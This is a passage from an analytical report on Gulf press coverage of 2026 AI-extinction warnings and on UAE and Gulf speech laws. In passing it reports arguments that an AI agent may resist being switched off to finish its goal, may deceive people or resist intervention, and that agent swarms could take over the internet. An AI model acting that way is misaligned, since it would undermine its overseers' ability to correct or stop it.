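| Sengupta, Arab News, Saudi Arabia, about 19 Sept | English, original | Opinion | Amodei, Coxon | Outside scrutiny, cooperation, training for workers | No; Gulf investment is a reason for a say |
| Al Eqtisadiah, Saudi Arabia, 20 Sept | Arabic, probably translated | Technology | Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei | Voluntary slowdown or government limits | None among its three routes to harm |
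| Akhbar Al Khaleej, Bahrain, 21 Sept | Arabic, original | Columns | King Charles, Anthropic researchers | Safeguards before it is too late | Blames Musk, Bezos and Altman |
| Okaz, Saudi Arabia, 10 Oct | Arabic, original | Opinion | Rumman Chowdhury, who doubts the extinction scenario | Education and accountability, without slowing innovation | No; Saudi investment is a reason to educate people |

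When these writers say who endangers humanity, they usually name an American company or its owner, or the US and Chinese governments. Editors also filed the news as foreign or technical. Emarat Al Youm ran both of its reports under lifestyle rather than in its local affairs section. Newspapers in most countries would probably do something similar with a story about an American company. Still, readers found the extinction warnings on pages where they would not expect an argument about Emirati policy.

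### What translators kept and dropped

Emarat Al Youm's report on Hubinger follows the BBC so closely that it repeats the BBC's sentence about asking Anthropic for comment. The report is fuller than its headline suggests and includes Hubinger's view that current models pose a low risk, his worry that AI may soon improve itself, and his admission that nobody yet has a plan for aligning superintelligence. It also mentions Anthropic's August safety report, in which the company called the risk of AI itself starting a catastrophe very small but was less confident of this than before.

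The same article reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC she was shocked by the researchers' posts. She suspected that the posts were partly marketing, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. She also urged investors not to put money into the company if those were its values. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, has invested in Anthropic, but the article doesn't mention this.

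This omission is weaker evidence of fear than it seems. An editor worried about offending the ruling family could have cut Hall's appeal, but the newspaper printed it. A translator working quickly from a BBC text would have had no reason to think of MGX, and the BBC had no special reason to mention it. Habit and haste seem to explain this article better than fear does, though an editor may have noticed the connection and judged the appeal harmless as long as the article didn't name MGX.

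The two Emirati reports on Amodei's essay give more support to press control as an explanation. Emarat Al Youm, in a report taken from the American site Axios, said Amodei wants democracies to agree on common safety standards and open parallel channels with authoritarian governments. A day later Al Bayan, which belongs to the same government-owned Dubai publisher, described the proposal as cooperation between governments, including those of countries with different policies and systems. Without the word "authoritarian", readers in the UAE have less reason to wonder which group their own country is in. Al Bayan also left out Amodei's most alarming claim, that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, and wrote more generally of severe harm.

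Al Bayan's writer may have worked from a blander source, so this contrast can't prove that anyone softened the essay on purpose. There can't have been a general rule against the harsher version, because Emarat Al Youm had just printed it.

Al Eqtisadiah gave the most systematic explanation of how AI could hurt people. People might deliberately use a very capable system for something catastrophic, such as designing a biological weapon. A system might cause harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it, by following their instructions literally in a way they didn't intend. Or it might develop a goal of its own that conflicts with human interests. The newspaper illustrated the danger of even slight misalignment with the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio's example of an army that relies on AI for decisions about nuclear weapons. It also reported Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly.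 A Saudi investor who read this would know roughly as much about the risks as a reader of the American business press.

The Gulf articles by Abu Shakra, Chebaro, Sengupta and the Sabq columnist describe how frightened Coxon was but omit his suggestion of a temporary ban. Emarat Al Youm's report on Hubinger omits it too. So does the Turkish state broadcaster's report, TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı*, which suggests that journalists probably dropped it when shortening a long thread.

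### Doubts about the companies' motives

Sky News Arabia asked in a headline why AI leaders wanted to slow down now, and the social media version began with the words "Suspicious timing". The article opens with an imaginary drug company that spends years promoting a revolutionary medicine and attracts billions from investors. The company then suddenly announces, before the drug is widely available, that it may be dangerous and that everyone should slow down.

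The Greek site Enikos had made the same comparison two days earlier in *AI: Θα μας σκοτώσει όλους μέχρι το 2030;* ("AI: Will it kill us all by 2030?"), asking whether a pharmaceutical company would ever want to slow research on its own drugs until it had the right antidotes. Enikos also covered the criticisms of Amodei's plan in more detail. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that companies worried about superintelligence could agree not to build it, and that demanding their preferred regulations in return looked like extortion. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan a cartel by another name, because a few dominant companies would be exempt from competition rules and would write the safety standards for everyone else. Other critics pointed out that Anthropic had close ties to the organisations it wanted as evaluators.

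These are serious objections to Amodei's plan, but they do not settle whether AI is dangerous, because a company can exploit a real risk for commercial advantage. Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares about ten weeks after the essay, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which fits the suspicion about timing. It is harder to see why a company about to approach investors would want its own staff to tell them that its products might kill everyone, and Hall herself wondered why anyone would say such a thing. The Okaz columnist of 14 September accepted that concern for safety was mixed up with competition, national security and attempts to protect market share, but still thought the danger worth preparing for.

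Suspicion of this kind in the Gulf press also tests one version of the press-control explanation. If state-aligned outlets existed mainly to protect state investments, Emirati media should have treated Anthropic gently, because MGX stood to gain from a successful listing. Instead, Sky News Arabia insinuated that the industry's leaders were acting in bad faith, and Emarat Al Youm printed advice not to invest. Whatever controls apply to these outlets do not seem to cover criticism of foreign companies in which Abu Dhabi owns a stake, though they may still cover criticism of the Emirati institutions that bought the stake.

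### Writers who believed the warnings

Several writers believed the danger was real. Abu Shakra, the managing editor of Asharq Al-Awsat, did not think Coxon had exaggerated. He repeated Geoffrey Hinton's estimate from late 2024 of a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades. He added that the dangers of AI, unlike the genie in the lamp, may not need anyone to release them.

Abu Shakra's explanation of how humanity got here is political. He describes a strategic alliance between right-wing radicals, big capital and technology magnates, with Musk at the centre, and ends with two cryptocurrency billionaires who gave £72 million to the party Reform UK. He also warns that companies have moved beyond facial recognition and are close to scanning people's intentions. Foreign reporters in the Gulf often raise surveillance, as the Associated Press did when Altman visited Abu Dhabi,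 but Abu Shakra does so without mentioning any government in the region. Press control would explain this omission, but a columnist who writes about world affairs and is most interested in Musk might also leave those governments out.

Rashid went furthest, writing in Akhbar Al Khaleej of a "satanic system" whose aims include letting machines rule over people, and suspecting that the possible destruction of humanity was deliberate. She quoted King Charles, who had told AI executives days earlier that the technology posed existential risks in the wrong hands. She named Musk, Jeff Bezos and Altman among the main backers of AI, and asked Musk what use his own warnings had been. Bezos founded Amazon, which has operated a large data centre in Bahrain since 2019, but she presented him as a distant billionaire rather than someone with a local business.

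A government that wanted to keep its citizens from thinking about extinction would hardly have allowed this column. The column's theory of the danger is also very convenient for local institutions. If a hidden system abroad is deliberately causing the catastrophe, a Bahraini regulator can do little about it, and the public has no reason to question the regulator.

Chebaro, a British-Lebanese journalist, came closer to an argument that applies to the Gulf. He reasoned that governments want advanced AI "precisely because of, not despite, the risks", since a dangerous capability is also a source of power. If one country slows down, others can catch up, so no state will stop alone. He included "medium powers" among the states competing for supremacy and noted that a slowdown would threaten the boom in AI infrastructure. Both points apply to Abu Dhabi, but his examples are the United States and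 China. His solution is also weaker than his analysis of the problem. He called a multilateral agreement on hard limits far-fetched, then concluded that the solution should be simple and that states should cooperate more in order to regulate.

Al Majalla focused more on the mechanism. Following an interview Hinton gave to the BBC, it explained that an agent with a goal can work out for itself what may help achieve it, such as getting more resources or avoiding being switched off. Nobody has to program the system to want to survive, because it only has to infer that it must keep running to finish the job. Hinton thought a 10% chance of extinction within ten years "not unreasonable" but did not offer it as a precise forecast, because humans have never before made anything that might become cleverer than they are. The magazine put the question of whether AI will destroy humanity on the cover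 of its current issue.

The Sabq columnist wanted companies to slow the race enough to understand the dangers and set controls, though not to stop scientific progress. He wrote this in a country that had declared 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence, so developmental optimism does not rule out all talk of slowing down. Saudi companies are not at the frontier, and a Saudi writer can recommend a pause among American developers without asking his own country for any sacrifice. Such a pause would do little harm to Humain's prestige and could give it time to catch up. The columnist does not make this argument, and a long slowdown might well hurt the Gulf's data-centre business. His position would become contentious at home only if he said that Humain should slow down too.

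### Losing the ability to manage without AI

The Okaz column of 10 October turns from extinction to dependence on AI. It starts from a Rolling Stone essay by Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, who argued that the industry's preoccupation with extinction had drawn attention away from job losses, bias, disinformation and the environmental impact of data centres. The column adds a 2025 study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions on which they had used AI. The more they trusted the system, the less effort they reported putting into critical thinking. The column correctly notes that these were self-assessments and cannot prove that AI weakens thinking.

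His other example is a Canadian tribunal's 2024 decision against Air Canada, whose chatbot had given a bereaved passenger wrong information about a refund. The airline tried to separate its own responsibility from the chatbot's and lost. He concludes that whoever hands a task to a machine must remain responsible for it. He says investment in AI is accelerating in Saudi Arabia, and argues that the country should invest in people alongside technology. He says he does not want innovation to slow down.

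Chowdhury is American, and many people who work on AI ethics share her view for reasons unrelated to Gulf censorship, so her column doesn't necessarily show the Gulf press steering readers away from a dangerous subject. An Indian columnist had made almost the same argument in The Indian Express a month earlier. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* doubted that anyone could calculate the probability of extinction from an intelligence that doesn't exist yet, and suggested that the more immediate danger was people surrendering their judgement to systems they could not scrutinise.

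The other Okaz column, of 14 September, comes much closer to a domestic debate. It argues that nobody could count on being safe if a highly capable system escaped control, because even people who never use AI rely on banks, power and transport that do. Highly digitised states have better defences but more points of attack, and the more a state depends on AI, the more a failure harms it. Developing states are less exposed but less able to recover. The column concludes that the safest state is one that can work both with AI and without it, which is not necessarily the one with the most AI. Such a state has to keep staff who can run essential systems by hand.

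He ends by arguing that every bank and institution should be able to say what would happen if the AI systems it relies on disappeared for a week or a month.

The argument isn't specific to Saudi Arabia, and he names no Saudi programme, but it describes the kingdom well. SDAIA promotes AI across government and business, and a reader in Riyadh would easily notice that, by his account, the most enthusiastic adopters have the most to lose. Of all these articles, this one has the most obvious consequences for domestic policy, because a Saudi ministry could act on it without waiting for a treaty or for Anthropic. It also suggests how Gulf writers can safely discuss a local weakness. He states a general principle, presents it as resilience, which every government favours, and leaves readers to apply it. It is unclear from the column whether he avoided examples out of caution or because he thought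 the point needed none.

### Investment as a claim to a voice

Sengupta, a senior editor at Arab News, connected the September warnings to Gulf money. He argued that the Gulf states have invested so much in AI research and infrastructure that they must take part in debates about its governance. He took the fears seriously, describing how autonomous systems might deceive people or resist intervention, but called predictions of extinction by 2030 "deeply disputed". He then turned to jobs and education, citing a Stanford study that found young Americans losing ground in occupations exposed to AI, mostly because companies were hiring fewer of them.

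He believes AI companies have a duty to the public to explain what has gone wrong, let outside experts examine their claims and raise concerns "without fear of punishment", and hold back products when serious safety questions remain open. He addresses these demands to Big Tech, but they would apply just as well to Humain or G42, or to the ministries that will use their models.

Investors in a dangerous technology have a stronger claim to be heard, as Sengupta says, but they also bear some responsibility for what it does. The first point gives citizens a reason to ask for a say in decisions about the technology, and the second gives them a reason to ask whether the investment was wise. Sengupta may consider the danger too uncertain for the second question to arise, and his article is consistent with that view. The article also matches how the UAE presented itself during Altman's visit in 2023,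 as a future leader in regulating AI.

### How much of this is specific to the Gulf

Egyptian and Lebanese outlets would be the natural comparison, because they share a language and much of their readership with the Gulf press, but their countries have no comparable AI programmes. In Egypt, the Shorouk News report on Coxon dealt with American companies and their staff, much as the Emirati reports did. In Lebanon, Ya Libnan ran an article about how much faster AI has made pharmaceutical research, with a caption saying that the purpose of slowing AI is to let human wisdom and AI advance together. Two examples are too few to establish how either country's press behaved, but neither points to a livelier debate there.

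Outlets further away published articles similar to those in the Gulf. Turkey's state broadcaster reported Coxon's resignation straightforwardly, as Emarat Al Youm did. A Greek article expressed much the same suspicion as Sky News Arabia, and an Indian one also turned from extinction to human judgement. Most of what Gulf outlets published could have appeared in any country that follows the American AI industry from a distance. This supports the objection that the Gulf's silence is ordinary.

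Sengupta's argument, by contrast, depends on the Gulf's money and would make little sense in Athens or Cairo. Singapore would be a better comparison than any of these countries, because its sovereign fund GIC, like MGX, has invested in Anthropic. Checking whether Singaporean newspapers mentioned GIC when they reported on Coxon and Hubinger would help show whether leaving out MGX is an Emirati habit or the normal way to report foreign news.

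### The war with Iran

Sengupta stated the war explanation more directly than anyone else in the sample. After his opening remark about the Iranian proxy, he wrote that regional turmoil made AI governance temporarily harder for Gulf governments to prioritise. On 11 September, *Why AI should worry us more than nukes* (Jagannathan, 2026) described the war between the United States and Iran as not over and apparently escalating again.

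Yet both men went on to write about AI. Jagannathan, a columnist in India, acknowledged that the war was serious, much as Sengupta did, before turning to a subject he considered more important in the long run. Abu Shakra, Chebaro, the Sabq columnist and both Okaz columnists do not mention the war with Iran.

The war may explain the lack of domestic dispute better than it explains any lack of coverage. Sengupta's remark is about governments, and ministries busy with air defence and blocked oil exports have less time for AI safety. If officials say little about the subject, journalists who depend on them have less to report. Columnists may also hesitate to question a national project while an enemy is attacking it.

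Iran's attacks on American-operated data centres in the region complicate this explanation, because they could have started a debate. Anyone living near a data centre can understand the danger of a missile strike without a theory of superintelligence. The Okaz columnist asks what a bank would do if its AI systems vanished for a month, but he doesn't connect this to the attacks, although a strike on a data centre is one of the likelier ways for it to happen in the Gulf. Perhaps the attacks led people to think of AI infrastructure as something the country must protect. A government can address that concern with air defences and spare capacity, but it is very different from the concern that the AI systems themselves could become dangerous.

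### From October to December

Arab News, an English-language Saudi newspaper, covered the subject for about a month. Besides the three columns already discussed, it published Majid Rafizadeh's *AI: Humanity's greatest opportunity or its most dangerous gamble?* (2026) on 17 September and Kaushik Basu's *How to stop the AI apocalypse* (2026) on 7 October. Its editors were evidently willing to print the word "apocalypse" in a headline. Basu is an Indian economist and Chebaro is British-Lebanese, so part of this apparently Saudi discussion is an international one published in a Saudi newspaper. The Arabic columns in Okaz and Akhbar Al Khaleej are better evidence of what writers in the region tell local readers.

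The two later articles in Arabic are calmer. The October column in Okaz turned from extinction to education, and Al Kaabi's article in Al Ittihad the same month warned against treating new inventions with suspicion. Two articles are too few to establish a trend, but they are consistent with the idea that concern in the Gulf rises and falls with events in America, since Coxon's resignation was no longer news by October. Apart from what Gulf ministers said that month, there is no clear example of a writer using the September warnings in an argument about a local programme. There is too little evidence to say whether the commentary continued in November and December.

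Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Amodei spoke at the Nasdaq that day about his father, who had died of a disease shortly before researchers found a cure, and about how AI might spare other families the same loss. The listing set a public price for the stakes held by Abu Dhabi's MGX and Qatar's sovereign fund, and gave business editors in both countries a local reason to cover the company. The business pages from that week would be a good place to look for the missing debate. A writer who reported the value of those stakes alongside Hubinger's estimate, and asked whether the government should keep them, would be engaging in domestic contest in the full sense.

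## The UAE's media and cybercrime laws, and who owns the Gulf press

A business writer in Abu Dhabi who asked whether the government should keep its stake in Anthropic would have to consider two bodies of law. Media law sets standards for published content, and its penalties are fines and the loss of licences. Cybercrime law applies to anything online, which now includes almost every newspaper article, and its penalties include prison. Neither forbids discussion of human extinction or loss of control over AI. If press control explains the lack of domestic debate, it must do so through general provisions on respect, reputation and rumour.

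### Standards for the media

The UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (55) of 2023 Concerning Media Regulation* (2023) replaced a press law from 1980. It requires everyone who works in the media to respect the state's system of government, its institutions and its "orientation and policy" at home and abroad, and bans them from spreading rumours or false news or publishing anything that might harm the economy. The law defines media as any information or news that reaches the public and isn't private correspondence, so it covers far more than newspapers.

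The UAE's *Cabinet Resolution No. (42) of 2025* (2025), issued in April 2025, sets fines for each breach, with four degrees of severity. The table gives the lowest and highest fines for the breaches most relevant to a critic of an AI programme. A dirham is worth about 27 US cents.

| Breach | Fine in dirhams |
|---|---|
| Disrespecting the system of government, state institutions or the supreme interests of the state | 50,000 to 500,000 |
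| Disrespecting the state's domestic or foreign policies | 50,000 to 500,000 |
| Undermining the legal, economic, judicial or security systems | 30,000 to 250,000 |
| Publishing material that may undermine the currency or the state's economic status | 20,000 to 150,000 |
| Publishing false news or forged documents | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Spreading rumours or misleading information | 10,000 to 80,000 |
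| Choosing inappropriate guests or contributors | 5,000 to 50,000 |

The fine for disrespecting government policy can be five times the fine for false news, so an editor has more to fear from sounding contemptuous than from getting a fact wrong. The UAE's *Cabinet Resolution No. (68) of 2024* also made editors responsible for choosing appropriate guests without explaining who counts as appropriate, so inviting an official or a company executive is safer than inviting a stranger with strong opinions.

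A committee of three to seven media specialists decides on breaches of the standards. It must consider the content's media, economic, political and social impact, so a widely read article presumably draws a larger fine than one with few readers. Anyone who objects to a fine must complain to the regulator itself, and if it doesn't reply within 15 days, the complaint counts as rejected. Fines double for a repeated breach within a year. The regulator can also close a media company for up to six months at a time or cancel its licence.

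The UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (11) of 2025* (2025) created the National Media Authority, which has been the regulator since 1 January 2026. The authority sets standards and monitors everything published or broadcast in the country. It also proposes the state's public messages, works to unify the state's "media discourse domestically and internationally", and runs the state news agency, WAM. The same body therefore supplies newspapers with official news about AI and judges whether their own articles are respectful enough, much as SDAIA both promotes and regulates AI in Saudi Arabia.

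### Crimes of speech online

The UAE Government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* (2021) took effect in January 2022. Article 52 punishes people who spread online reports that are false, misleading or "contrary to what has been announced officially". The minimum penalty is a year in prison and a fine of 100,000 dirhams. It rises to two years and 200,000 dirhams if the report turns public opinion against a state body, or if it appears during a crisis or emergency. The English translation leaves it unclear whether a prosecutor must also show likely harm, for example to the economy or public order. The Arabic text prevails in case of conflict, according to the official portal's entry for the law, the UAE Government's *Federal Decree-Law on Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* (2021).

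Article 25 allows up to five years in prison for publishing something with intent to mock the state or its institutions or damage their reputation. Article 19 makes it a crime to run a website or account that breaches the media standards, punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of 30,000 to 300,000 dirhams, or both. The law has no public-interest defence.

The authorities can also order people to remove "illegal content", which includes anything, true or false, that would reduce public confidence in how a government body does its job. Anyone who ignores such an order faces a fine of 300,000 to 1 million dirhams.

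These provisions still appear to be in force in late 2026. A decree of April 2024 changed Article 21, which deals with terrorist groups, according to HAS Law Firm's *Combating rumors and cybercrimes*. The penal code also changed in October 2026, but WAM's *UAE Government issues Federal Decree Law amending certain provisions* (2026) describes amendments about retribution and suicide, not speech. Ali's *UAE*, a March 2026 article in the Dubai daily Gulf News, quoted a legal consultant who called the 2021 law the main legal reference for online content. The article also presented one year and two years in prison as maximum sentences, but the law sets them as minimums.

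### An article about AI agents

Suppose a foreign engineer living in Dubai posts an article on her own website, using only public information. She argues that the federal government's plan to hand many of its services to AI agents is unsafe because officials can't check what the agents are doing or take over quickly if they fail.

She may need a permit, because the media law requires one from any individual who provides advertising or media content on social media or by similar means, even unpaid, and defines media content to include opinions. A first offence brings only a written warning, and later ones bring fines of 20,000 and then 50,000 dirhams. The regulator might well ignore an unpaid blog, because the only detailed rules for individuals cited in the schedule of fines are about advertising.

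The National Media Authority could also treat her article as disrespect for domestic policy, depending largely on its tone. If she recommends delaying the plan until someone has tested the agents, she can present that as advice, but the committee would have an easier case if she called the plan reckless.

Article 52 could apply if ministers had announced that the agents were safe, because her claim would then contradict an official announcement. Its two-year minimum would apply if her article turned readers against the ministry or appeared during the war with Iran. Article 25 would be harder to use, because the prosecutor would have to show that she meant to damage an institution's reputation. An engineer who explained how to make the system safer could credibly deny that.

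The authorities might prefer to order her to take the article down, which they can do without a trial. She would have three working days to complain to the body that issued the order, but she would have to comply even if she complained. If the body rejected her complaint or didn't answer within a week, she could appeal to a federal court in Abu Dhabi. The court would hear the appeal in private, and its decision would be final. The public might never learn of the order, so the number of prosecutions is a poor guide to how often the state enforces this law.

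Her position would be much worse if she worked on the system and used what she had learned there. Article 45 of the UAE's cybercrime law sets a minimum of six months in prison, a fine, or both for disclosing confidential information from one's job. Article 7 sets a minimum of seven years in prison for leaking confidential government data. The law counts any company as a government entity if a public body owns at least 25% of it. The Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models for the Abu Dhabi government, would surely qualify, and G42 might, depending on the size of the public stake.

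Most of the American warnings of September 2026 came from people inside the companies. Coxon mainly reported what he and his colleagues believed. An employee in Abu Dhabi could probably do the same without breaking the rules on confidential data, but he would still have to worry about Articles 25 and 52. American AI companies also have their staff sign confidentiality agreements, but an employee who breaks one usually faces a civil claim rather than seven years in prison.

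### What a foreign resident risks

Most people in the UAE are foreigners, so the engineer is a more typical resident than an Emirati columnist. Besides fining or imprisoning her, a court could confiscate her devices and ban her from using the internet. When Emirati courts sentence a foreigner to prison, they can also order deportation under the general penal code, although the cybercrime law doesn't mention it. A foreigner's residence permit usually depends on a job, so if her employer dismissed her to avoid trouble, she might have to leave the country even though no official had acted against her.

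She might be able to settle an Article 52 case before it reaches court. The prosecution can drop the charge in return for a payment of at least 50,000 dirhams, half the minimum fine. The attorney general can still place her under supervision or bar her from the internet afterwards. If she settles, no court decides whether her article was lawful, so later writers have no ruling to rely on.

Publishing abroad doesn't fully protect a critic. The law applies to offences committed outside the UAE if they harm its interests, and to offenders who later enter the country. A researcher in Washington who often attends conferences in Abu Dhabi therefore has some reason to be careful. But fear of Emirati law probably isn't why foreign critics such as Toukan leave out catastrophic risk, since their accusations of surveillance and repression must annoy Gulf governments at least as much as a warning about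 it would.

### The same article in Riyadh, Doha and Kuwait City

A Saudi resident who wrote the article about a Saudi ministry would face a vaguer law. The kingdom's Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 allows up to five years in prison and a fine of up to 3 million riyals (about $800,000) for online material that harms public order. Criticising SDAIA carries an added risk because the crown prince chairs it. Under a 2017 counter-terrorism law, portraying the king or crown prince in a way that offends religion or justice is punishable by five to ten years in prison. An article about faulty software should fall well outside that offence, but a cautious editor might still not risk publishing it.

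Qatar amended its penal code in 2020 to criminalise false or biased news, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 riyals (about $27,000). The prosecutor must show that the writer intended to harm national interests, stir up public opinion or undermine the social or public order. That requirement ought to help an engineer who argues in good faith.

Kuwait's 2006 press law bans a list of subjects, including insults to religion and the emir, and a 2015 cybercrime law extended much of the list to the internet. An article about unsafe government software doesn't clearly fall under any of these bans. In 2024, however, the emir suspended parliament, where members used to question ministers in public. In 2026 the government issued a decree against undermining the "prestige of the military", according to CounterVortex's *UN rights office decries escalating repression across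 Middle East*, a blog post relaying a UN statement. Criticising a ministry's use of AI agents may therefore be safer in Kuwait than criticising the army's.

### Arrests during the war with Iran

The UAE used its laws on online speech heavily in March 2026. On 14 March, WAM's *UAE Attorney-General orders arrest of 10 defendants for expedited trial* (2026) announced the detention of ten people of various nationalities over videos of the Iranian attacks. Some videos were real footage of air defences intercepting missiles, and others were AI-generated scenes of explosions. The attorney general objected to them "whether real or fabricated", partly because they could undermine confidence in the authorities. The next day, WAM's *Attorney-General orders arrest of 25 defendants of various nationalities for expedited trial* (2026) reported the arrest of three more groups. The first had shared authentic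 footage, the second had shared fabricated or misattributed clips, and the third had praised a hostile state and its leaders.

*Criminalizing Truth* (2026), a statement on the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) website, cites news reports that Abu Dhabi police had arrested 109 people by 20 March and 375 by 8 April, though the second figure may include the first. The same statement, as published by SMEX, a Lebanese digital-rights group, puts the arrests in Qatar at 313 and says that all six Gulf states banned people from filming the attacks and from sharing or commenting on footage of them.

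Total arrests exceeded 1,000, according to Amnesty International's *More than 1000 arrested in sweeping war related crackdown on expression* (2026). Amnesty documented eight cases itself and relied mainly on official announcements, local media, foreign embassies and local rights groups for the rest. Amnesty's *Gulf states arrest over 1,000 and strip citizenship for online war posts* also mentions reports that the UAE had detained dozens of British nationals for photographing or filming attacks. Kuwait and Bahrain stripped some of their citizens of their nationality. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *The Gulf region and neighbouring countries* (2026) accuses most governments in the region of using the war to intensify existing repression.

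Residents learned from these arrests that people can be arrested for posting something true, and that foreigners are not exempt. Someone who saw a neighbour arrested over a genuine video might become more careful about other subjects too. But the cases don't show that the UAE would jail someone for criticising an AI programme. Governments at war often restrict pictures of missile strikes because an enemy can use them to correct its aim.

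The bans may also have affected debate about AI more directly. Pictures of a data centre damaged by an Iranian strike, and accounts from people whose bank or clinic stopped working, would be the most persuasive evidence in an argument about depending on AI for essential services. Residents who shared such pictures risked arrest. The war may therefore have limited debate partly by tightening press control, as well as by taking up people's attention.

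### Owners and press-freedom rankings

Journalists have to satisfy their outlet's owner as well as the law. Most of the outlets that have carried news of AI risk belong to a government, a ruling family or a company with close ties to either.

| Outlet | Owner | Connection to the state |
|---|---|---|
| The National | International Media Investments (IMI), Abu Dhabi | Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the UAE's vice-president, controls IMI |
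| Sky News Arabia | IMI and the British broadcaster Sky founded it as a joint venture | As above, on the Emirati side |
| Emarat Al Youm and Al Bayan | Dubai Media Incorporated | The Dubai government owns the company |
| Khaleej Times | The Galadari family of Dubai | Private, reportedly with a minority government stake |
| Arab News and Asharq Al-Awsat | Saudi Research and Media Group | Listed on the Saudi stock exchange; members of the ruling family have chaired it |
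| Okaz | Okaz Organization for Press and Publication | Saudi shareholders; the government has a say over the choice of editor |
| Al Jazeera | Al Jazeera Media Network | The Qatari state funds it |

A technology reporter at The National who wanted to call G42 dangerous would be in an especially awkward position, because the newspaper's owner, Sheikh Mansour, and his brother Sheikh Tahnoon both help to run the company. Sheikh Tahnoon formed G42, and in 2023 Sheikh Mansour became chairman of Mubadala, which owns part of it. Sheikh Mansour also proposed the National Media Authority, the regulator that would supervise the article. The decree that set it up credits the proposal to the vice-president, deputy prime minister and chairman of the Presidential Court, all posts that he holds.

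Some media owners elsewhere also have a stake in AI. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns the Washington Post. But an American reporter whose editor refused a critical story about Amazon could offer it to a competitor unconnected to Bezos. In the UAE, a competing newspaper would probably belong to another ruling family or depend on its goodwill, and the same media standards would apply.

Paris-based Reporters Without Borders (RSF) ranks 180 countries by press freedom each year, with 1 the best. The 2026 ranks come from The New Arab's *Post-Assad Syria sees improvement in press freedoms amid worldwide decline*. The 2025 ranks come from RSF's text for that year, except the UAE's, which is calculated from its 2026 rank and its rise of six places.

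| State | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 79 | 75 |
| Oman | 134 | 127 |
| Kuwait | 128 | 136 |
| UAE | 164 | 158 |
| Bahrain | 157 | 170 |
| Saudi Arabia | 162 | 176 |

The UAE's improvement probably doesn't account for the wartime arrests, since an index published in spring must be based mostly on the previous year. Saudi Arabia ranked just above Iran.

These rankings make Kuwait a less convincing example of a freer Gulf state, because it now ranks well below Qatar and slightly below Oman. Qatar looks like the better place to test the press-control explanation, since it also has its own large AI programme, Qai. Even there, RSF considers reporting on domestic politics a "real challenge". Al Jazeera has long been much bolder about other governments than about Qatar's, so Qatar's high rank doesn't mean that reporters there could easily investigate Qai.

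RSF also gave the most prosperous Gulf states relatively good scores in 2025 for the economic conditions of their media, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain the lack of debate. Newspapers with wealthy owners could afford to hire a reporter who specializes in AI safety.

### What journalists leave out

Laws and ownership indicate what journalists might fear, but not what they actually leave out. Interviews or anonymous surveys could help, but there seems to be no published survey of whether Gulf journalists avoid criticising AI programmes. A researcher in the UAE would need a permit from the authorities to run one online. Article 47 of the country's cybercrime law allows imprisonment, a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 dirhams, or both for conducting an online survey without a permit, and the prison term is longer if the researcher intends to harm the country's interests.

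Self-censorship could work without any orders. An editor who receives the engineer's article can't tell whether it counts as disrespectful, because the standards don't define the word. He would gain one interesting piece by printing it, but if he misjudges it, he may face a fine, a closure or the loss of his visa. He can avoid the problem by asking for something on AI in general. The writer soon learns to offer that instead, and after a few years neither of them may think they are acting out of fear.

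Indifference would produce many of the same articles, though. The two can look different where a writer comes close to a local subject and then stops. The Okaz columnist did this in September 2026, when he warned about dependence on AI without naming a Saudi system. But he may have seen no need for an example, and one column is weak evidence about the whole press.

The ordinary habits of technology journalists also favour the people who build AI. Officials were the leading sources in Al Attar and Al Faisal's sample, and the best opportunity to question Altman in 2023 was at an event organised by institutions that hoped to gain from AI. The National Media Authority's duties include supplying newspapers, broadcasters and social media platforms with finished articles and pictures through WAM. A reporter on deadline can use WAM's material about an AI project without legal risk, while investigating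 the project takes weeks and might lead to a fine.

Technology reporters in other countries also rely on press releases and company events, but in the UAE the organisations behind the events are often state bodies, and contradicting their announcements can be an offence. The 2024 regulation requires a clear separation between advertising and editorial content, but an official announcement about a government AI project isn't advertising in the ordinary sense, so a newspaper can print it as news.

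Foreign correspondents have more freedom in practice than the rules give them. Those who work for licensed foreign offices must renew a permit every year, and the 2024 regulation holds them to the same content standards. Yet the Associated Press openly criticised the UAE in its 2023 report on Altman's visit. That was before the present standards and fines took effect, and a large American agency is harder to punish than an engineer who runs a website. Still, the report is evidence that the state tolerates some criticism it could legally punish.

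### What the law deters

Article 52 also covers false or misleading reports that "spread terror among people". An over-eager prosecutor might try to apply this to a headline about human extinction within ten years. Emarat Al Youm, which the Dubai government owns, printed such a headline in September 2026. Officials evidently didn't consider extinction a forbidden subject, at least when an American researcher was talking about American companies.

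No Gulf state is known to have prosecuted anyone for criticising the safety of an AI programme. This is only weak evidence that such criticism is safe, because so few people have published any that prosecutors have had almost nobody to charge, and removal orders and settlements may leave no public trace. Without a known case, the argument that press control limits this debate has to rest on what the laws allow and how the state has used them against other speech.

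The provisions most threaten a writer who names a local institution and claims it is failing. "AI agents may one day escape human control" does not offend any ministry. "The government should publish its safety tests before it hands services to AI agents" mildly criticises a policy and carries a small risk. "The ministry's agents have been making dangerous mistakes, and officials have hidden them" could breach several articles of the law at once, especially if it is true and the evidence comes from an employee. Reports of this last kind are also the most useful to the public. An American journalist could base one on leaked documents, but an Emirati employee who leaked such documents would risk at least seven years in prison.

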